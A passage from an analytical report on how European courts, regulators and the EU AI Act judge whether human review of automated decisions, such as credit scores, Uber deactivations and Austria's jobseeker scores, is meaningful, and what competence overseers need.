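If a score is a solely automated decision, the person scored can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this phrase means on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her creditworthiness. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment.

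The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person. It does not have to publish its algorithm, as cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it can be required to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's.

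German courts turned this into fairly concrete instructions. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes in her data would have altered it. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) adds that the court ordered the data protection commissioner to take action against SCHUFA, but let the commissioner choose which measure to take. LG Bayreuth was even more specific and told the agency to state what the score would have been without each item of data.

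Information of this kind could indirectly help an applicant detect a hollow review. Suppose the applicant who moved to the country last year learns that the low score came almost entirely from a lack of local records. If they had already sent the bank several years of foreign statements, and the bank gave the score as its only reason for refusal, they would have grounds to suspect that nobody had read the statements. They could not be sure, because an officer might have read them and found them unconvincing. The agency could not resolve this doubt, because it can explain how the score was calculated but does not know what happened at the bank.

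The same information would be at least as useful to the loan officer before the refusal. An officer who knew that the score was unacceptable only because local records were missing would know what to look for in the file. But Article 15 gives the right to this explanation to the person whose data the agency processed, so the bank would have to obtain it by contract or ask the applicant for it.

The applicant has a firm claim to the explanation only if the score was a solely automated decision, which depends on how strongly the bank drew on it. Applicants may therefore need to prove the bank's reliance on the score before they receive information that would help them prove it. The Federal Court of Justice's presumption largely solves this problem for people whose refusal closely followed a score.

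The Dresden Higher Regional Court had required SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of its criteria almost regardless of whether the person asking had suffered a disadvantage. In October, the Federal Court of Justice set aside four of the Dresden rulings, and the cases must be heard again there, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). René Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA does not have to provide the additional information for now. A person can demand a deeper explanation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat.

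Hubrig objects that this reduces the right of access to a means of limiting damage after the event. It also makes systematic checks harder. To find out whether a bank's officers ever look beyond the score, a consumer organisation would want to compare refused applicants with people who had similar scores and got the loan. The successful borrowers have suffered no disadvantage, so they cannot demand the deeper explanation.

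## How have national courts and regulators judged real reviewers?

Few national courts have examined what human reviewers actually did with a system's output. The most detailed rulings concern Uber's fraud team and advisers at Austria's employment service. Two Amsterdam courts judged Uber's team differently, and a regulator and two courts considered the Austrian advisers' role between 2020 and 2025. At both organisations, employees formally had the final say, and the dispute was over whether that was enough.

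### Uber's fraud team in Amsterdam

Uber uses software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, describes a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that the deactivations were automated decisions. Uber replied that its Operational Risk team had made them.

According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that the software only produced a fraud signal. It said a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Based on this explanation, the court found in March 2021 that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim.

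Requiring two people to agree protects drivers against one careless reviewer, but it protects them much less if both reviewers look at the same fraud signal and neither hears from the driver. A general explanation of this kind also describes how a team is supposed to work, not what two employees did in a particular case. A driver who has never met the risk team can hardly prove that it did not read the file. According to Pitane Blue, the drivers' unions objected that the court had placed too much of the burden of proof on workers.

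The drivers did better in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Their lawyer believed it was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). In April 2021 the district court also ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers in the UK within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But that was a default judgment, so the court had no evidence from Uber about its reviewers.

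On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding about the fraud team. It held that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers assisted the drivers. Uber still relied on its risk team, but the court looked for signs that the team's work could affect the outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says Uber also maintained that its decisions about these drivers were final, with no possibility of reactivation.

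Contact with the driver matters because an accurate fraud signal can still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long detour. Two reviewers can confirm the detour from the GPS record, but if only the driver knows that the police had closed the road, the second reviewer doesn't help unless someone asks the driver.

The two courts reached opposite results on much the same process. The district court accepted a description of what the reviewers could do, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had done. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a scholar's note on the three appeal rulings, reports that the appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests for information but refused one driver's.

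The successful drivers gained a right to an explanation. The appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the drivers, like credit applicants, first had to show that the decisions were solely automated despite the human review. Uber then had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court accepted that trade secrets might limit this explanation, but it did not accept them as a reason to withhold everything.

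Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though there was no solely automated decision. Under that approach, a driver could obtain the explanation first and use it to judge whether the review had been real.

Uber did not provide the explanation that the appeal court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. The case concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court did not penalise Uber for the quality of the human review.

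### Austria's jobseeker scores

The Austrian dispute began before the system was in full use. From 2016 the country's Public Employment Service (AMS) developed software to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It used data such as age group, gender, education, health and care responsibilities to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. AMS guidelines told advisers to treat the result as a starting point for a conversation and to make the final assessment themselves.

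In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system with effect from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to make its use mandatory. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) summarises the authority's reasons in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The authority objected mainly that no law expressly authorised this profiling, but it also thought the system breached Article 22. It conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS itself and were not open to outside review, and that some advisers might still base their decision entirely on the score. The authority also argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

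The Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition in December 2020. It considered the guidelines binding within the AMS and relied on their instructions for advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make an independent decision. It also pointed to the advisers' training. The court declined to consider whether hurried advisers would follow the instructions. It treated that as a question of whether the AMS enforced its rules, separate from whether the system was lawful.

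That separation would protect almost any token review, because an organisation can always tell its reviewers to think for themselves. The loan officer's bank could tell its officers this and still expect them to review 160 files a day.

The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling and then set aside the lower court's decision on 21 December 2023. It rejected the authority's complaint that the law did not describe the data precisely enough. But after SCHUFA, the advisers' formal right to make the final decision did not settle the case, because the score itself might be a solely automated decision if it decisively guided their actions. The court restated this test in June 2026, in a dispute over an access request (Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026)).

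The AMS case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which again ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. This time the court examined the advisers' role in more detail. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed jobseekers before making an assessment. They could see a detailed explanation of each classification, and every regional office had a representative who could check results that seemed implausible. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction to a score. Offices tracked corrections so they could intervene if advisers routinely accepted the software's results.

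The training was unusually relevant because it told advisers to look for things the software did not consider, including motivation, debts and housing problems. The software also recorded education on a three-point scale that ended at a high school diploma, so it could not distinguish a chemist with a doctorate from someone who had left school at eighteen. An adviser who knew this would have a specific reason to question the score. Such knowledge is more useful for reviewing a case than a general course on algorithms.

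The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases. The data protection authority had submitted expert reports on people's tendency to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court found "no indications" that AMS advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their guidelines and the monitoring.

This conclusion rests largely on the design of the process, which weakens it. Monitoring would help expose superficial review if managers acted on it, but the AMS never made the system mandatory. A pilot had begun at the end of 2018, and figures on how often its advisers corrected the score would be better evidence than rules that allowed them to. Training only partly addresses the authority's concern about shorter appointments, because an adviser may know that the score ignores debt and still not have time to ask about it.

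The AMS's victory had little practical effect. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project has definitively ended and that the AMS has had to delete all the system's data, so there will be no further evidence of how advisers use the design the court approved.

### Fines where no human took part

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. This was the largest fine for automated decisions and, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the second-largest under the GDPR. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the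 Dutch authority did not have to judge a reviewer.

Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. The authority found that the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and others permanently. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It said it would appeal.

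For suspected fraud, the CNIL mentions only the temporary blocks. It does not mention permanent deactivations, which were the subject of the Amsterdam case and the stage at which Uber relied on its risk team. The fine therefore gives little guidance on how the Dutch authority would treat a token human review.

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, also had too little human involvement for review quality to be the main issue. It scored its riders and let those with higher scores choose their working hours earlier. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders could not obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. It fined the company another €5 million in November 2024.

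In 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the rejections when customers asked. The case is close to the loan officer's work, but it concerned what a company must tell customers about an automated refusal, not how well an employee reviewed one.

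Regulators can more easily prove that nobody reviewed a decision than that somebody reviewed it badly. A system log can show that an account closed seconds after the software raised an alarm. If an employee had pressed "approve" in between, the regulator would also have to find out what that employee read and whether they could have refused. A company that adds such an employee after a fine may remove the clearest evidence of a breach without improving its decisions.

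The announcement of the Uber fine does not address that risk. In *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, Ravia and Hammer (2026) quote the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Read literally, her words require only a glance, although the authority had already asked for much more in its advice on tax inspections.

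### The Dutch advice on risk selection

The Dutch tax administration uses automated rules to select some tax returns for an official to check. A rule might select returns from first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. In 2024 the government asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, how Article 22 applied to this process. The authority gave general legal advice in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) and did not investigate what any official had done.

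In the authority's view, an organisation may select cases automatically without a specific law if the people selected face no significant consequences until an official has meaningfully intervened. The official must understand how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. At a minimum, the official must check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the person selected. In the first-time homeowner's case, the official must check whether the return contains a mistake, without treating the selection as evidence of one.

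Unlike the court cases, the advice makes competence decisive. If an official does not know precisely how the rule works, the authority considers the decision solely automated, even though a person handled the file. The organisation would then need a specific law authorising it. The Netherlands has a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling.

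The knowledge requirement may be too strict for some files. An official might check every figure in a tax return against bank records without knowing why the software selected it. That official has properly reviewed the tax bill, and calling that decision solely automated would be odd. But the official cannot tell whether the software was right to select this taxpayer. That matters if the same rule selects the same person every year, because the authority says repeated selection may itself become a significant effect. The requirement therefore makes more sense for judging the selection than for calculating the tax.

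The advice also limits which systems an organisation can use. The authority says an organisation cannot use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly check, because the person selected could not challenge it effectively in court. It gives the weights in a neural network as an example of criteria that people may be unable to check. In such a case, more training for the official would not solve the problem.

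The Dutch government accepted much of this, but in July 2025 two state secretaries told parliament that what makes human intervention meaningful had not been definitively determined (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). They also agreed that without clear documentation it is almost impossible to establish whether a decision rests solely on profiling.

In the same document, the state secretaries said that, as far as they knew, risk selection had consequences for people only after meaningful human intervention. It is hard to see how they could be confident of that unless public bodies documented what their officials did.

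### What counted as evidence

Contact with the person affected is the clearest difference between the Uber appeal and the final AMS ruling. Uber's reviewers had no record of hearing drivers before permanent deactivation, whereas the AMS required an interview before every assessment. Two cases do not establish a general rule, and the regulators' guidelines do not require a conversation. An adviser could also interview someone and still accept the score. But contact gives a reviewer information that the software lacks, which may be a reason to reject its output.

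Access to the reasons for a score can have a similar effect. The AMS advisers could see why the software had placed someone in a group and could ask a colleague to check the result. A loan officer who receives only a number from a credit agency can do neither.

Written instructions were persuasive at first but later proved to be weak evidence on their own. They helped the AMS in 2020 and Uber in 2021, but higher courts overturned both decisions in 2023. The AMS eventually won with a fuller account of its process, in which interviews, technical safeguards and monitoring supported the instructions.

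Recorded reasons could have helped in both disputes, but neither process reliably produced them for the cases that matter most. AMS advisers had to document a jobseeker's disagreement with their assessment. If an adviser accepted a wrong score without thinking and the jobseeker did not object, this rule would leave no record of the mistake. A short note on what the adviser had considered beyond the score would be more useful, although a hurried adviser could copy the same note into every file.

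Courts judged competence mainly from descriptions of staff and training. The district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account of a specialised team with relevant knowledge, and the Austrian court twice relied on the AMS's training. The Dutch advice discussed competence most directly, but no official's knowledge was at issue. The Uber, Foodinho and Hamburg fines mainly concerned other problems. No court or regulator in these cases tested reviewers with a file containing a known mistake, and no organisation lost solely because its reviewers were badly trained.

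### Who has to prove that the review was real?

The GDPR requires controllers to show that they comply with the basic data protection principles, including lawfulness. The Court of Justice repeated this in SCHUFA, but national courts have applied it unevenly to human review. Amsterdam courts accepted a general explanation from Uber in 2021 but held a lack of concrete examples against it in 2023. German courts have eased the burden on credit applicants by presuming that a score influenced a refusal.

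The Austrian court was more willing to trust the organisation. Once the AMS had shown that it had suitable rules and controls, the court did not consider general research on how people follow algorithms enough to cast doubt on its advisers. This is partly understandable, because the authority had prohibited the system before its mandatory introduction, so there was less practice to examine. But if courts took the same approach to a system in daily use, an organisation could benefit from never having checked whether its reviewers followed the rules.

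The Amsterdam appeal court's approach is better suited to established systems, because the company controls nearly all the evidence. It can look up how long a reviewer had the file open, whether anyone contacted the person affected and how similar cases ended, and it can ask the reviewer. If the company has used the system for years and cannot produce one case in which the review made a difference, a court has good reason to doubt that the review was real.

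## What does the EU AI Act require of overseers?

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, and must explain how to do so. The deployer must choose suitable overseers and give them the power to act. A regulator applying the Act can examine whether the overseer was equipped to oversee the system without first deciding whether a human really made the decision, as the courts had to do in the Uber and AMS cases.

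### From the provider to the loan officer

Article 14 places the first duty on the provider, which in the loan officer's case is the company that sells the bank its scoring software. That company must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the software's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the software, such as a panel listing the records behind a score. It can also specify measures for the bank to carry out, such as phoning every applicant who has a short credit history.

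Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances reduce its accuracy, how to interpret its output and which oversight measures apply. The instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups "when appropriate". That information would help an officer assess the applicant who moved to the country last year, but the words "when appropriate" give the provider some room to leave it out.

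The bank must follow the instructions and, under Article 26(2), assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It may organise its own staff and resources as it chooses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this assignment as the deployer's only explicit oversight duty. According to the paper, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly oblige deployers to set up complex oversight, and the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires them only to observe passively and to suspend use if risks arise.

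The monitoring duty is still useful. If the bank has reason to consider that the system threatens applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Without monitoring, it will rarely have such a reason. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, but this concession does not extend to Article 26(2), so they still need competent overseers.

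Article 27 requires a bank to assess a credit scoring system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the bank will implement human oversight, and the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Like the impact assessment under the GDPR, this assessment describes the review process before it starts.

The deployer depends on the provider for information that the provider may not have. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for providers of recruitment software. They warn that a provider who builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical details it needs. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully, and training its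 recruiters better would not supply the missing information.

A bank that develops its own scoring software is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. If the bank only buys finished scores from a credit agency, it is less clear which of them is the deployer. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system "under its authority". The agency could argue that it only sells a score, and the bank could argue that it never operates the system. If the bank's argument succeeded, the agency would have to assign competent overseers, even though its staff cannot grant the loan. The SCHUFA case exposed a similar gap in the GDPR.

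### Five abilities, applied to the loan officer

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, partly to detect anomalies. The loan officer would need to know that the score relies on domestic credit records and is less informative about people who have few of them.

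Monitoring is harder for the officer. If an update doubles the refusals in one district, an officer who handles files from the whole country may see only two or three of them a week and miss the increase. The credit-risk manager, who compares districts, would probably notice it. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, so the bank can plausibly divide the required abilities between several people, provided that at least one of them has each ability.

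Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly where the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. It does not require them to be able to resist it. An officer who sees a warning about over-reliance at every login is aware of the bias but may still approve every refusal the system recommends.

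The duty to enable awareness of automation bias also falls on the organisation with less influence over the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that only the provider has this duty, although psychological research also attributes the bias to individual, motivational and organisational factors that the deployer controls. For example, the software company can write a warning about the bias, but the bank decides that officers should get through 160 files a day. Shifting much of the responsibility for oversight to deployers was discussed during the legislative process, but the final text of Article 14 does not reflect those discussions.

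Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. OQ's score of 85.96% is easy to misread. An officer who took it for a mark out of a hundred would think it quite good, although it placed OQ in a category of significantly increased to high risk. The officer needs to know what the percentage predicts and how it compares with other applicants' scores.

Point (d) is the power to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The software must therefore let the officer record a different outcome. A provider could technically comply with a design that takes one click to accept a refusal and a twelve-field form to override it, but it would be hard to call that effective oversight. The bank decides whether the officer may use the form. If it capped overrides at 2% of files a month, an officer who had reached the cap would no longer have the authority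 that Article 26(2) requires.

Finally, point (e) requires that overseers can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". A bank is unlikely to let every loan officer switch off scoring for the whole country, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow it to reserve this power for the credit-risk manager. In lending, a safe state presumably means that applications wait for a person to decide them, since refusing everyone by default during an interruption would make matters worse.

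This list suits a system that produces a score for a person to review. It fits AI agents less well, because they plan and carry out many steps by themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the control Article 14(4) presupposes is difficult to establish for them. Suppose the bank's software decides which documents to request, contacts the applicant's employer and drafts the refusal. By the time the officer sees the draft, the agent may already have made a mistake, such as failing to request a document it needed. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the human set rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then inspect what it did and refine the rules. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14. It would require a different competence, because the overseer would have to foresee how an agent might go wrong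 as well as judge a finished case.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that checks faces filmed by a station camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human to act in every case, and the only part that expressly mentions competence. The word "separately" matters because a second checker who can see that the first has confirmed a match may simply agree. But even independent checkers look at the same pictures, so both may make the same mistake if the camera image is blurred. Similarly, two Uber reviewers could both confirm that a driver took a detour without learning about the closed road. The system's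 log must identify the people who verified the match, so an authority would at least know whom to question.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception removes the second check where a mistake may do the most harm. For credit scoring, the Act does not require a human to confirm individual decisions.

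### What "necessary" competence means

Article 3 of the AI Act defines about seventy terms, including AI literacy, but not competence or human oversight. Articles 14 and 26 do not require an exam, a certificate, a professional qualification or a minimum number of training hours. If a bank showed its officers a one-hour video about its scoring system, a regulator who thought this inadequate would have to explain what more was necessary.

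Overseers presumably need enough competence to perform the tasks in Article 14(4) and carry out the measures in the provider's instructions, so the competence required depends on the system. An officer who understands a bank's current scoring model may not be competent to oversee its replacement. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and to provide training where appropriate. If the provider's instructions are written for overseers who understand default probabilities, a bank will find it difficult to claim that overseers who don't understand them are competent.

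The AI Act covers loan officers, recruiters and border guards, so there are good reasons not to define competence more precisely. A single exam for all of them would probably test general facts about AI, which are less useful to a loan officer than knowing how the credit score they work with treats short credit histories. Technical standards could set more specific requirements, but a European standard on human oversight is still in draft.

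A larger limitation is the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2), which does not expressly oblige anyone to check that overseers use their abilities. Article 14 requires the provider to deliver a system that people are "enabled" to oversee, which is sensible because the provider cannot control whom the bank hires or how hard they work. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign people who "have" certain qualities.

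Time and willingness to disagree with the system are both conditions for a real review, but the wording mentions neither. Time can only come under "support", which the Act does not define. That reading is reasonable, because an officer with three minutes per file is hardly well supported. No term in the wording covers willingness to disagree. The Robodebt staff had both understanding and formal power, so they might have satisfied much of Article 26(2).

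### Capacity or results

This wording allows two readings of the oversight duty. On one reading, the provider and the bank comply if the officer is able to recognise a wrong score and override it; on the other, they comply only if oversight reduces the harm from wrong scores.

The capacity reading follows the text more closely, because Article 14 requires a system that people "can" effectively oversee and lists the abilities this involves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models how far penalties can keep oversight effective, adopts this reading. It holds that a human must be able to override the system, and that mere presence is neither required nor enough. The paper adds that outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer assigned and trained someone, and that procedure is a poor proxy for ability.

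Supporters of the results reading can point to the word "effectively" and to Article 14(2), under which oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Baum and Laux likewise conclude that effective oversight requires more than a human in the decision chain. But a literal duty to achieve results would be too strict, because even an excellent officer will miss some wrong scores. The Act requires oversight to "aim" at reducing risk, so not every missed error is a breach.

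The readings differ less once somebody has to prove the capacity. Suppose the bank gives its trained officers twenty files with scores it knows are wrong, and they accept nineteen of them. It would be hard to claim that these officers can interpret the output correctly. The capacity reading, taken seriously, therefore also requires evidence of performance, although the test would be a pattern of results rather than a single mistake.

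Article 9 gives some support to this view. The provider must judge that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, and must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 40 out of every 1,000 applicants. If officers catch half of these errors, 20 wrong refusals remain, but if they catch only a tenth, 36 remain. A provider that relies on human review to make the risk acceptable cannot know which figure is closer without testing reviewers. But Article 9 does not expressly require such a test, and the provider would probably run it with its own volunteers, who may have more time than the bank's officers.

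*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether overseers monitoring the system for a set period detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the outputs accurately.

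Checklists are cheap, but Langer and colleagues warn that auditors who use them may assume compliance without ensuring that oversight works. They add that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available.

Empirical tests require expertise in studying human behaviour, which a small lender is unlikely to have, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed definition. The bank can establish that a score relied on someone else's debt, but whether a refusal was unfair may depend on which definition of fairness it uses, and the definitions can conflict.

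Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it could miss cases where human review is only a formality. A bank whose officers have certificates, override buttons and three minutes per file may get a clear result on the checklist, so no test would follow. Testing a random sample of organisations would avoid the problem, because even those with clear checklist results might be chosen.

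An officer who catches every planted mistake in a test may still approve real refusals a week later without reading them. A conduct test under the GDPR would treat those refusals as solely automated decisions. Under the capacity reading of the AI Act, the bank might have complied, unless it had denied the officer the time or support to do better. An applicant harmed by a capable but inattentive officer would therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

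### AI literacy and the 2026 amendment

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 weakened it in July 2026, but it was already qualified. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations originally had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. Even before the amendment, therefore, a bank that had trained its staff conscientiously could have defended itself if one officer had learned little.

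The amendment removed the requirement for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. That level was vague, but a regulator could compare a bank's training with it. It is harder to show that a course failed to "support the development" of literacy, because a short annual video arguably does so even if most people forget it.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the regulation, give the legislators' reasons for relaxing the earlier standard. Stakeholders had reported that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it created an additional burden, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, must recommend common objectives. These measures may improve training,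 but they do not restore the earlier standard.

Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, because Article 26(2) did not change. Its wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, is identical to the earlier version in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Article 4 covers all staff who deal with any AI system, including an employee who uses a chatbot to draft letters. Article 26(2) covers only the people who oversee a high-risk system, and what they need to know depends on that system. A general course might teach the loan officer that AI can be biased, but to oversee the scoring software, the officer also has to know which applicants it tends to underrate and what other evidence to look for.

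The new statement that organisations need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and the legislators left Article 26(2) as it was. The text therefore does not support the argument, which a bank could make, that the legislators wanted to relax training requirements generally and that authorities should interpret "competence" generously. Once Article 26(2) applies, a bank could breach it even while complying fully with Article 4.

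### Which systems escape

The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, perform a preparatory task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, or detect departures from earlier decision patterns. In the last case, it must not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.

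On 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on these high-risk categories. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft contains no exemption for systems that keep a human in the loop, so a bank cannot avoid the categories by adding a loan officer. This removes the incentive for token human sign-off that exists under Article 22 of the GDPR.

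WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) notes, however, that human involvement can indicate that one of the exemptions applies. Software that polishes an assessment a recruiter has already written may qualify, because the recruiter has done the assessing. The exemption for detecting patterns depends on "proper human review", so a provider could wrongly claim it for a tool whose flags people accept without checking.

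Providers may be most tempted by the exemption for preparatory tasks, since almost any recommendation prepares a decision in some sense. The draft's examples are narrower. WSGR Data Advisor mentions a tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search them. The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. It also reports that a component of a larger high-risk system can avoid being classified as high-risk only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

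At the bank, software that copies salaries from scanned payslips into a table could plausibly qualify. Software that also sorted the applications by how promising they looked would be much less likely to qualify, because the order could affect how carefully officers read them. The Home Office's visa tool had that kind of influence, although it supposedly only allocated applications.

None of these exemptions applies to the scoring software itself. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and assessing someone's creditworthiness from their personal data is profiling. The software is therefore high-risk even if the bank calls the score preparatory or gives it little weight. DLA Piper (2026) reports that software for calculating how much capital a bank must hold against its loans typically falls outside the credit category, unless the bank also uses it to assess borrowers.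 Checks for money laundering are often outside it too, because they are not usually meant to measure creditworthiness.

Providers decide whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the documentation. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. If a provider wrongly declares its system exempt and nobody checks, a deployer could use it for years without receiving instructions on oversight.

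### When the duties begin

The duties for systems listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI that is a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one, apply from 2 August 2028 if the product must undergo a third-party safety assessment.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already installed. For example, if a company lawfully sells the first copy of its scoring software to a bank in October 2027, another bank could, according to the recitals, start using the same unchanged model in 2029 without additional obligations.

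The exemption also covers the second bank's own duties. Article 111(2) refers to "operators", which include deployers, so the bank would not have to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2). Its loan officers would work with the same software in the same year as officers at a bank that had bought a newer model, but the AI Act would require only the other bank's officers to be competent.

The Act does not define a significant change in design, so it is unclear whether retraining a credit model on recent data, for instance, would count. A provider might also hesitate to add a screen explaining each score, even though it would help officers review the scores, if the change could bring the system under the full set of duties.

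The Commission could clarify some of this, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission said it would publish separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. The draft is not binding. The consultation on it ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

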